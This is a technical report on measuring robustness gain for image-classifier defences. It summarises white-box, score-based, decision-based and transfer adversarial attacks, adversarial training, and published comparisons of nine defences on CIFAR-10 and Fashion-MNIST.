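# Robustness gain: measuring what a defence adds over no defence, across attackers with different access

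## Attackers, defences and what is measured

Robustness gain measures how much harder a machine-learning model is to attack with a defence than without one. It is always measured against a particular kind of attacker, because a defence that stops someone who has a copy of the model may do little against someone who can only send it queries, and vice versa. The measure came from research on image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "truck", and its parts are easiest to see there.

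### An adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model errs. The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. The picture looks the same to a person, but the label given by GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet photo collection, changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes it.

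The noise moved each value in the picture by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Random noise of that strength would usually have had no effect. Goodfellow and his co-authors instead computed, for every value in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's loss (the number that training tries to make small), and then moved every value by the same amount in the harmful direction:

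x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, J the loss and ε the step size. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that such a small step suffices because networks behave fairly linearly, so small changes add up. If a network takes a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average magnitude m, then an attacker who moves each value by ε in the right direction shifts the sum by εmn. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so n is large even when ε is tiny. Random noise pushes the sum up about as often as down, so most of it cancels.

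### The threat model: goal, access level and budget

An attack's success or failure means little unless the reader knows what the attacker was trying to do and what they had to work with. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call a description of these the threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Someone measuring a defence specifies the threat model by choosing the attacker's goal, access level and budget.

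An attack can be untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do, or targeted, meaning that the model must return one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder, and the difference can be large. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and colleagues, 2020) tested nine defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. In one setting, an undefended network correctly labelled 77.7% of the attacked pictures when the attack was targeted, and 25.9% when the same attack method was untargeted. Sometimes only one kind of error is of interest. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

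The perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make to an input. Researchers write it as ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original input and x′ is the altered one, and the value of ε depends on the norm they use to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets the attacker shift every value by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Attackers without the weights usually also have a query budget, which limits how many times they may query the model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also includes computing effort when describing an attacker, since an attack that needs a week of processor time is a different threat from one that needs a second.

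These choices also determine what would refute a defence. If its designers claim robustness to ℓ₂ changes of size 1.5, an attack that stays within ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 may be informative, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break, because the designers never claimed to resist it. For the same reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against directly comparing attack success rates across threat models.

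### What each attacker can compute

An attacker with the weights can run the model on their own machine and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, just as training computes it with respect to the weights. One backward pass shows which way to change every pixel to increase the loss. This is a white-box attack, and the panda is an example.

An attacker who can see the model's output scores (the probability it assigns to each label) but not its weights cannot calculate the gradient but can estimate it. They change one value in the image slightly, query the model again and see how far the probability of the correct label moves. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating one full gradient this way takes thousands of queries. Much of the work on score-based attacks therefore goes into ways to search with fewer queries, for instance by random walks.

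The same method fails when the attacker sees only the top label, because a slight change to a picture nearly always returns the same label. The label is informative only near the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible pictures where the model's answer changes. A decision-based attack therefore starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong and searches along the line back to the original until it finds the point where the label changes. The attacker then queries the model around that point to find which way the boundary faces, uses this to move along the boundary towards the original picture, and repeats the procedure.

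An attacker who has the training data but cannot query the model must train a substitute classifier on that data, run a white-box attack against it, and submit the resulting pictures to the real target. This transfer attack can succeed because classifiers with different architectures tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples. An attacker who can also query the target for labels can strengthen the attack by replacing the original training labels with the target's and training the substitute on those, so that it imitates the defended model rather than a generic one.

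Mahmood and colleagues set out which capabilities each of these attackers needs:

| Attacker | Weights | Output scores | Top label | Training or test data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | yes | yes | yes | |
| Score-based | | yes | yes | |
| Decision-based | | | yes | |
| Transfer, with label queries | | | yes | yes |
| Transfer, without queries | | | | yes |

In the first three rows, each attacker has everything the next one has and something more. The pure transfer attacker in the last row does not fit this order. It has a training set, which the decision-based attacker lacks, but it cannot make queries as that attacker can, so neither is simply the weaker of the two.

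Definitions of "white-box" and "black-box" also vary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the white-box attacker full knowledge of the system, including the training data. Its black-box attacker knows neither the architecture nor the training data. Grey-box attackers fall in between, such as one who has data from the same distribution as the training set. Under this taxonomy, the transfer attacker in the bottom row of the table is not a black-box attacker, because it holds the actual training set, although Mahmood and his co-authors call the attack "pure black-box". Below, "black-box" means only that the attacker lacks the weights, so this report gives the specific access level alongside the label.

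An attacker at any of these levels may also use an adaptive attack, which is one tailored to the defence. The relabelled substitute is an example. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, because researchers tuned the existing attacks on older defences, and a new defence may defeat them by accident. For instance, the new defence may make the gradients useless to the attacker (gradient masking) without removing the model's errors.

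### Two kinds of attack output

Attacks are designed with either a fixed budget or a minimal perturbation in mind. A fixed-budget attack looks for an error within a given perturbation budget, and the result for each input is success or failure. A minimal-perturbation attack has no fixed limit and looks for the smallest change that makes the model err, so the result is a distance.

A linear classifier can illustrate both fixed-budget and minimal-perturbation attacks on a single input. Suppose the model answers "cat" whenever the score w·x + b is positive, the score for one picture is 3, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 20. An attacker who may change each pixel value by up to ε can lower the score by at most 20ε. A fixed-budget attack therefore fails at ε = 0.1, where the score falls to 1, but succeeds at ε = 0.2, where it falls to −1. A minimal-perturbation attack returns 0.15,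 the change per pixel at which the score reaches zero.

Attackers cannot compute such an exact answer for deep networks, so they approximate it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a widely used fixed-budget attack, takes many small gradient steps and pulls the picture back inside the budget after each one. DeepFool, a minimal-perturbation attack, treats the network as linear around the current picture, jumps to where the boundary would then lie, and repeats until the label changes. The fast gradient sign method is also a fixed-budget attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that its inventors designed it for speed rather than to find the smallest perturbation.

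From the two outputs come the basic measures:

- Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a fixed-budget attack. Many papers call it robust accuracy.
- Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal.
- Minimal perturbation is the size of the smallest change that makes the model err, which researchers average over the test inputs or report as a median.

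Accuracy under attack and attack success rate often do not add up to 100%. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An untargeted attack then makes it mislabel 540 of those 900. Accuracy under attack is 360 out of 1,000, or 36%. The success rate is 540 out of 900, or 60%, if the evaluator attacks only the pictures that the model had right. Papers differ on whether they impose that condition. In a targeted attack, the sum falls further short of 100%, because a cat labelled "frog" counts as an error by the model but not as a success for an attacker who wanted "dog".

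All of these figures are estimates, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. An attack that misses an existing error makes accuracy under attack too high, and one that finds an error but not the nearest one makes the minimal perturbation too large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives an example from earlier work, which had reported 70% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.7 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can label that correctly 70% of the time if the classes are at all balanced. The attack used in the earlier work must therefore have missed errors that existed.

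Researchers now rely on standard attacks, partly to limit this problem. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget, each listed with its clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack.

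### Adversarial training

Researchers measure adversarial training more often than any other defence. The developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and updates its weights so that it classifies the attacked inputs correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, giving equal weight to the ordinary loss and the loss on attacked digits. The error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on digits with random noise of the same strength, and the error rates under attack were still 86.2% and 90.4%. The benefit therefore came from training on noise chosen to cause errors rather than on noise in general.

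Those numbers describe resistance to a one-step attack that the model had met in training. The 2017 paper with the grey-picture argument put the method in the form that later work adopted, as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x′, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the picture within the budget that gives the highest loss. In the outer part, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even on that picture. The networks trained with multi-step PGD as the inner attacker resisted multi-step attacks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, training against stronger attacks makes models more resilient, but the repeated attacks add a lot of computation to training and the model usually loses some clean accuracy.

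### Why accuracy under attack needs a baseline

Suppose a developer reports that a defended classifier keeps 60% accuracy under attack. To judge the defence, one also needs the undefended baseline, which is the same model's accuracy under the same attack without the defence. The published version of *Beware the Black-Box* includes two CIFAR-10 results close to 60%, both against an attacker who holds all the training data, can query for labels, and attacks through a substitute model. One defence, The Odds are Odd, runs a statistical test on noisy copies of each input, and its accuracy under an untargeted attack called MIM works out at 57.8%. Another, BaRT-10, applies a random series of image transformations before classification, and its accuracy under the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack works out at 58.1%.

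The undefended network scores 25.9% under the first attack and 98.6% under the second, Carlini–Wagner. So The Odds are Odd added about 32 percentage points under the first attack, while BaRT-10 took away about 40 under the second. BaRT-10's transformations are so harsh that they also lower the network's clean accuracy by 44 points. The Carlini–Wagner attack has little effect on the undefended network in this setting, probably because it searches for very small perturbations, so an image that only just crosses the substitute's decision boundary often fails to cross the target's.

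Even when the baseline is known, "robustness gain" does not always mean the same quantity. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword*, use the name for a ratio of perturbation sizes. Mahmood and his co-authors answer the same question by subtracting one accuracy from another, and call the result "defense accuracy improvement". A gain of 2 means that the attacker needs changes twice as large if it is a ratio, or that the model gets two more attacked pictures right in every hundred if it is a difference in percentage points. The difference cannot exceed 100 points.

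## Gain as a ratio of perturbation sizes

Rahmati and colleagues define robustness gain for one defence, adversarial training. They run the same attack on an adversarially trained network and on a regular one, measure the perturbation that fools each, and divide:

η = ℓ₂(adversarially trained network) / ℓ₂(regular network)

A gain of 1 means that the training made no difference to the attacker, and a gain of 2 means that the attacker needs changes twice as large. A value below 1 would mean that the defence had made the network easier to attack. The ratio has no units, so pixel values can run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, as long as both networks use the same scale. It doesn't measure absolute size, so even with a gain of 17, the changes the attacker needs could still be too small to see.

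For a linear classifier, you can calculate the gain by hand. The smallest ℓ₂ change that flips the answer is the distance from the picture to the decision boundary. This distance is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. Suppose the regular classifier gives a picture a score of 3 and its weight vector has length 6, so the distance is 0.5. After adversarial training, the score is 2 and the length is 1, so the distance is 2. The gain is 2 / 0.5 = 4, even though the score fell.

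For deep networks, the measured perturbation size depends on the attack, and its meaning differs slightly with the attacker's access. A white-box attack such as DeepFool stops when the label changes, close to the nearest error it can find. A decision-based attack keeps shrinking the perturbation until its query budget runs out, so the measured size is whatever it has reached by then. Any report of a decision-based gain should therefore state the query budget, because the gain at 1,000 queries can differ from the gain at 20,000.

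### The white-box figure

Rahmati and colleagues compared an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, with an adversarially trained version. For the white-box attack, they ran DeepFool on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built the attack on the distance formula for linear classifiers. If f is the score whose sign decides between two labels, each step is the shortest one to where the linear approximation of f reaches zero:

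r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

With many labels, DeepFool does this calculation for every wrong label and steps towards the boundary it estimates is closest. At the end it lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% so that the picture lands just past the boundary. The method is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation, though in the original paper's experiments it usually came close and needed fewer than three steps.

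The perturbations had an ℓ₂ size of 0.209 on the regular ResNet-50 and 3.618 on the adversarially trained one, a gain of about 17. But DeepFool needed fewer steps on the adversarially trained network, with a median of 2 rather than 4 and a maximum of 4 rather than 15. The gain doesn't reflect this difference because it compares only the sizes of the perturbations.

Rahmati and colleagues do not state how they averaged the 1,000 sizes, and the choice of average can change the gain considerably. Suppose three pictures need perturbations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 on a regular network and 3 each on a trained one. Dividing the means gives a gain of 10, dividing the medians gives 15, and averaging the three separate ratios gives about 16.7. (If the published sizes are means, each is also an area under a robustness curve.) The choice of average may affect the published numbers. *GeoDA*, an earlier paper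 by three of the same researchers and a fourth co-author, gives DeepFool's median ℓ₂ size on a regular ResNet-50 as 0.026, about an eighth of 0.209. A different average or a different pixel scale could explain the gap. A different average might also change the gain, whereas a different scale would cancel out of the ratio.

The measured gain also depends on the quality of the attack. "DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" plotted the same kind of ratio in 2015, without the name, for a CIFAR-10 network that was trained further on pictures made with the fast gradient sign method. The training looked more beneficial when robustness was measured with the fast gradient sign method than with DeepFool, and the fast method missed a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data. On the original network, its perturbations were about five times as large as DeepFool's.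 When DeepFool was used both to make the training pictures and to measure robustness, the gains were much smaller than 17, at about 1.4 for that CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for networks on MNIST, after brief extra training.

### Three attacks that see only the label

In the black-box tests, Rahmati and colleagues ran three decision-based attacks at a range of query budgets on 300 ImageNet images that both networks classify correctly.

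Boundary Attack, the oldest of them, is a random walk. At each step it tries a small random move that brings the misclassified picture closer to the original, and keeps the move only if the picture is still misclassified.

HopSkipJump also uses the moves that Boundary Attack would discard. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) follows the general procedure for decision-based attacks. The attacker finds the boundary, uses all the points queried there to estimate which way the boundary faces, moves and repeats. Each move goes in the estimated direction, away from the correctly labelled region, and the attacker halves the step until the result is misclassified. The next search back towards the original usually ends at a boundary point closer to it.

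*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) estimates the direction in much the same way but relies on it more heavily. The attacker searches outwards from the original picture along the estimated direction until the label changes. This is the shortest route to the boundary if the boundary is flat and the estimate is right. The attacker then repeats the procedure from the new boundary point, using about 1.4 times as many queries on each round as on the last, because a rough estimate does little harm early on.

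The *GeoDA* paper compares the attacks on a regular ResNet-50, using 350 pictures. These are the median ℓ₂ sizes:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| GeoDA | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, low-frequency changes only | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

Perturbation sizes from different papers are not very comparable. Chen and colleagues also ran HopSkipJump on a regular ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with 100 images, and report medians of 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84 at the same three budgets. Their median at 20,000 queries is less than half the figure in the table. Both sizes in a gain ratio should therefore come from the same experiment, as they did for Rahmati and colleagues.

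At every query budget, Rahmati and colleagues' three black-box attacks needed larger perturbations on the adversarially trained network than on the regular one, so the training helped. But the black-box gains were generally lower than the white-box gain of 17, and they rose as the attacker made more queries. The paper shows the black-box gains only as curves on a chart, so they can't be compared exactly with the 17. Rahmati and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds less when the attacker knows less about the network. The black-box gains could also be lower because the attacks had not yet converged.

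The result comes from a short paper that covers one defence and one architecture. The paper also omits the perturbation budget used in the adversarial training, which presumably affects the gain, since a network trained against larger changes should take larger changes to fool. The gain of seventeen was measured on one pair of networks, so quoting it as the gain from adversarial training in general would be a mistake.

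### The flat-boundary explanation

Rahmati and colleagues attribute the lower black-box gain to the shape of the decision boundary. Their argument starts from the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary, which a decision-based attacker needs most but cannot compute.

To estimate the normal from labels, the attacker stands at a boundary point and adds N random perturbations u₁, …, u_N, one at a time. They write sᵢ = +1 if the network then gives a wrong label and sᵢ = −1 if it gives the right one, and compute

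ŵ = Σ sᵢuᵢ / ‖Σ sᵢuᵢ‖₂

If the boundary is flat, a perturbation leads to a wrong label exactly when it points partly towards the wrong side. Multiplying each perturbation by sᵢ reverses the ones that don't, so all N point partly towards the wrong side. Their components parallel to the boundary are random and mostly cancel in the sum, which therefore points roughly along the normal.

A curved boundary makes this harder in two ways. First, the label depends partly on how the boundary bends, so the signs are less reliable. Second, the normal is no longer the same everywhere, as it would be on a flat boundary, so the normal at the attacker's current point differs from the one they want, which is the normal at the point nearest the original picture.

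The last step is that adversarial training flattens the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found this in a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family. They trained it further on attacked pictures and compared cross-sections of the boundary before and after. The curvature of the loss, measured around 100 test pictures, also dropped sharply. To check that flatness was more than a side effect, they trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no attacked pictures. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the penalty raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training.

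If that is right, flatness both helps and hurts the attacker. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss around a picture with a quadratic and show that the smallest fooling perturbation has a length of at least

(‖g‖ / ν) · (√(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1)

where g is the gradient of the loss, c is how much the loss has to rise before the label changes, and ν is the largest curvature. Set c and ‖g‖ to 1. With ν = 4 the bound is 0.5, and as ν falls to zero it rises to 1. Flattening the loss thus pushes errors further away, which is where a white-box gain comes from. It also makes the surface more predictable, so that a crude search finds the errors that remain. In the same study, at a budget of 4/255, the regular network kept 38.0% accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The elaborate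 attack had lost nearly all of its advantage over the simple one.

DeepFool's faster convergence fits this explanation, because DeepFool also treats the network as linear. Rahmati and colleagues traced the attack on one image and found that its path from the original to the final image was close to a straight line on the trained network and less straight on the regular network.

It is less clear how much flatness helps a decision-based attacker. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the HopSkipJump estimate that tightens as the boundary gets smoother, which supports the argument. But the bound applies to the average estimate over unlimited samples, while a real attacker has a few hundred queries per round to find a direction in 150,528 dimensions. In *GeoDA*, Rahmati and colleagues split the attack's error into a part due to curvature, which shrinks with every round, and a part due to the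 limited number of queries, which remains. Flattening the boundary mainly reduces the part due to curvature. The argument also explains little about Boundary Attack, which never estimates a normal.

Their best evidence comes from comparing two attacks. On the regular network, GeoDA and HopSkipJump reached almost the same perturbation size for the same number of queries. On the adversarially trained network, GeoDA's perturbations were much smaller than HopSkipJump's. Of the two, only GeoDA assumes outright that the boundary is flat, so this result would be expected if training had made that assumption more accurate. A general weakness of the trained network against label-only attacks would have helped HopSkipJump just as much.

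The comparison supports the claim that a flat boundary favours attacks designed for flat boundaries. It gives weaker support to the claim that flatness is why black-box gains fall short of 17, since HopSkipJump's gain fell short as well. GeoDA was also already ahead on the regular network, by 19% at 1,000 queries and 43% at 20,000, according to the table above, which comes from an overlapping group of researchers using the same architecture. The relevant measure is therefore how much that lead grew after adversarial training, which the 2021 paper does not quantify.

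### Later measurements of curvature

Two of the researchers who developed robustness gain later helped to design an attack that depends less on the boundary being flat. In *CGBA*, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) note that GeoDA's straight-line search gets worse as the boundary curves and can miss a narrow region of errors. Their attack searches along a semicircle between the original picture and the current boundary point. If the boundary is flat, the semicircle crosses it at the foot of the perpendicular from the original picture, because any angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. The attacker therefore finds the nearest boundary point in the search plane even when the estimated normal is somewhat off. Reza and colleagues also report that boundaries are fairly flat for untargeted attacks and more curved for targeted ones.

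*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) extended this attack to measure the curvature of the decision boundary. Earlier work had mostly measured the curvature of the loss, which is easier to compute. Sun fits a circle through successive boundary points and reports the logarithm of its curvature. For ImageNet perturbations of ℓ₂ size 30 to 40, the log-curvature was 3.24 on a standard ResNet-50 and between 0.17 and 0.80 on three robust ones. On CIFAR-10, all seven robust networks also had flatter boundaries than the standard one. Networks defended by randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, had flatter boundaries too. These results agree with the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), which treats flatness as a general property of robust models, not just adversarially trained ones.

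This is good evidence that robust networks have flatter boundaries, at least for targeted attacks, but GeoDA works only as an untargeted attack. On the standard ResNet-50, Sun found the untargeted boundary far flatter than the targeted one (values between −0.89 and 0.12, against 2.23 to 3.24), so adversarial training may have less to flatten. Sun did not measure the untargeted boundary on the robust networks.

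It is still unclear whether the flatness makes a decision-based attack more efficient. Sun warns against using curvature to judge how fast an attack converges or how often it succeeds. Untargeted attacks converge faster and face flatter boundaries, as Rahmati and colleagues would predict, but they are also easier because any wrong label will do. One detail of Sun's set-up suggests the opposite, since Sun ran the attack for 60 rounds on the robust ImageNet networks and 40 on the standard one, citing a difference in convergence speed. Sun's new attack, which uses the curvature estimates to choose its path, slightly beat the best earlier version after 1,000 queries (a mean ℓ₂ size of 62.78 against 63.91), but Sun tested it only on a standard network.

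A direct test would compare the error in the estimated normal on a standard network and on its adversarially trained counterpart. Sun measured a large error on a standard CIFAR-10 network, about 48 degrees when the attack began with 10 queries per estimate and 38 degrees when it began with 40, but did not measure it on an adversarially trained one.

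## Gain as a difference in accuracy under attack

Mahmood and colleagues measured gain by counting pictures rather than by comparing perturbation sizes. Their measure, defense accuracy improvement, is a subtraction:

A = D − V

D is the defended model's accuracy on the attacked pictures, and V is the accuracy of the undefended ("vanilla") network under the same attack. Mahmood and colleagues describe A as a percent increase, but it is in percentage points.

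D and V come from the same attack method but different sets of attacked pictures. An attacker who can query the target for labels trains a new substitute for each defence, and each substitute yields different pictures. The sets should differ, because reusing pictures made against the undefended network would overstate the robustness of any defence that merely differs from it.

### How much gain is possible

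D can't exceed 100%, so A can't exceed 100 − V, and no defence can gain much against an attack that barely hurts the undefended network. Mahmood and colleagues therefore read A alongside V and offer three guide values. When V is about 99%, they accept a gain of zero but not a negative one. When V is about 85%, a gain of 10 points may count as good. When V is about 40%, they want a gain of at least 25 points.

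These rules of thumb don't follow from a single principle. A gain of 10 points at V = 85% removes two thirds of the errors, while a gain of 25 points at V = 40% removes about two fifths. The stated reason for the 25 points is that the attack then fails more than half the time, but at V = 40% any gain above 10 points would achieve that.

Because of the ceiling, a defence can show a smaller gain against an attack it handles better. BUZz-8, a defence that combines eight networks, handled every picture correctly under the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, but its gain was only 1.4 points because V was already 98.6%. Under untargeted MIM, it handled 92.6% of the pictures correctly, but its gain was 66.7 points because V was only 25.9%.

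### Nine defences against transfer attacks

BUZz sends each picture to several networks, each of which first applies its own secret transformation. If the networks all agree, BUZz returns their label. Otherwise it returns a "null" label, which marks the picture as adversarial. *The Odds are Odd* can also flag pictures in this way.

Besides these two and BaRT, the study covers six defences:

- ComDefend compresses the picture with one neural network and reconstructs it with another.
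- Feature Distillation applies a form of JPEG compression tuned to classifiers.
- The distribution classifier (DistC) resizes and pads the picture at random many times, then classifies the spread of the resulting outputs.
- ADP trains several networks together so that they spread their remaining probability over different wrong labels.
- ECOC gives each class a code word and has several networks predict its bits.
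- k-WTA replaces the network's activation function with a discontinuous one, which masks gradients.

Mahmood and colleagues left out adversarial training because developers can add it to almost any of the nine defences, which would make the source of the gain unclear. Their results therefore do not bear directly on the 17-fold gain that Rahmati and colleagues measured.

The undefended networks were a ResNet-56 with 92.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a VGG16 with 93.6% on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The attackers all used transfer attacks. One had the whole training set but no queries, and the others had label queries and 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data. For CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 pictures, but an attacker with queries can make more. The attacker shifts each picture slightly in a direction that affects the substitute's output,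 queries the defence for a label, and adds the new picture to the set. This is done for four rounds, each of which doubles the number of pictures.

Each attacker then ran six attack methods on the substitute, each in a targeted and an untargeted version, for twelve attacks in total. Three of the methods, the fast gradient sign method, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, appeared earlier. BIM repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, and MIM adds momentum to BIM, so that each step partly continues the previous ones. EAD is a variant of Carlini–Wagner that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes.

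The attack set-up is from *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019). They gave the fast gradient sign method a budget of 0.05 of the pixel range on CIFAR-10 (about 13 of 255 steps) and 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST (about 38 steps). The later study has no score-based or decision-based attacks. Mahmood and colleagues excluded these because a little randomness in a defence may stop them, so their gains apply only to transfer attackers.

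These are the undefended network's accuracies under the untargeted attacks, in percent. "With queries" means the attacker who has all the training data and can also query for labels:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no queries | CIFAR-10, with queries | Fashion-MNIST, no queries | Fashion-MNIST, with queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign | 44.3 | 33.4 | 42.9 | 23.4 |
| BIM | 45.3 | 38.7 | 36.3 | 12.3 |
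| PGD | 45.5 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 11.8 |
| MIM | 38.4 | 25.9 | 35.1 | 11.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.3 | 98.6 | 91.4 | 96.1 |
| EAD | 91.9 | 98.7 | 90.5 | 93.9 |

### What the defences gained

Against the attacker with queries and all the training data, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points under every attack on CIFAR-10. The exceptions were BUZz-8, which gained 66.7 points, and The Odds are Odd, which gained 31.9, both under untargeted MIM. Seven defences also gained less than 25 points under every attack on Fashion-MNIST. The exceptions there were BUZz-8, which gained 80.9 points under untargeted MIM, and BaRT, which gained up to 39.7 under targeted MIM. The Odds are Odd gained at most 3.6 points on that dataset.

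The 25-point result for CIFAR-10 has less evidence behind it than "every attack" suggests. The undefended network kept at least 77.7% accuracy under all six targeted attacks, and more than 98% under the untargeted Carlini–Wagner and EAD attacks. Even a perfect defence could not have gained 25 points under those eight attacks, so only the other four provide evidence for the result.

To see how the gain depends on the attacker's data, Mahmood and colleagues concentrated on untargeted MIM, which did the most damage to the undefended network. The table gives the undefended accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, followed by each defence's gain in points:

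| | 1% of data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended accuracy | 79.3 | 59.7 | 42.6 | 39.2 | 25.9 |
| BUZz-8 | 20.0 | 37.4 | 52.1 | 55.0 | 66.7 |
| BUZz-2 (two networks) | 10.3 | 23.1 | 31.6 | 34.4 | 49.3 |
| The Odds are Odd | 10.4 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 31.9 |
| BaRT-10 | −32.5 | −20.8 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 12.3 |
| Feature Distillation | −3.6 | −14.6 | −1.0 | 0.7 | 13.8 |
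| ComDefend | 10.9 | 7.8 | −6.7 | −6.3 | 8.4 |
| DistC | 0.7 | −11.2 | −11.7 | −12.2 | −1.0 |
| ECOC | 14.0 | −18.3 | −14.5 | −16.3 | −3.0 |
| ADP | −6.2 | −18.5 | −19.9 | −21.6 | −11.2 |
| k-WTA | −1.8 | −25.8 | −24.1 | −24.3 | −12.4 |

BUZz-8's gain more than triples from left to right, but its own accuracy under attack falls from 99.3% to 92.6%. The gain grows because the undefended network loses far more accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the undefended network already falls to 13.5% accuracy when the attacker has a quarter of the data, and BUZz-8's gain stays between 80 and 83 points from there on.

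For other defences, the sign of the gain can depend on how much data the attacker has. ECOC appears to help against an attacker with 500 pictures and to hurt against one with 12,500, while BaRT-10 shows the opposite pattern.

Some of the negative gains are hard to explain. ADP has slightly higher clean accuracy than the undefended network, so one would expect it to do at least as well under attack, but it does worse, and Mahmood and colleagues say they have no adequate explanation. They attribute k-WTA's losses partly to a mismatched baseline, since they built it in a different software library and its clean accuracy was about five points lower. I doubt the library explains the whole loss, because five points is small next to a loss of 25.

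Small gains and losses deserve little weight. The set-up uses 1,000 pictures per attack, so chance alone can move the difference between two accuracies by about four points. The tables also give only one value for each setting. Rebuilding a defence adds variation. Under the best untargeted attack, BUZz-2 handled 68% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly in the 2019 paper and 75.2% in the later study.

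### The designers' own defence

BUZz has by far the largest gains, but three of the four researchers behind the comparison (Mahmood, Nguyen and van Dijk) had also designed it. They built it to resist the strongest attacker in the study, a transfer attacker with label queries and the full training set, whereas the papers behind most of the other defences had concentrated on white-box attacks. The BUZz figures may still be correct, but they need independent confirmation more than the others do.

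There are also two reasons to think a better attack could lower BUZz's gain. First, the attacker in the study discards any picture that BUZz gives a null label, because the substitute has no such label. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the attacker's loss of this training data is part of why BUZz and The Odds are Odd do well, but they leave open whether an attacker who trained on the null labels would do better. Second, the substitute is a single ordinary network, while BUZz-8 is eight networks with different transformations. Mahmood and colleagues considered an attacker who imitates a few representative transformations, but in the 2019 paper they left that test for future work.

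The null label also affects what the gain means. The study counts a flagged picture as a success for the defence, so BUZz-8's 92.6% includes pictures that it flagged instead of classifying. That is reasonable if a person can look at the flagged pictures, but less reassuring if the attacker only wants to stop the system from recognising something.

### The cost in clean accuracy

All the defences with large gains also lowered clean accuracy. BUZz-8 lowered it by 17.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.8 on Fashion-MNIST, and The Odds are Odd lowered it by 21.4 on CIFAR-10.

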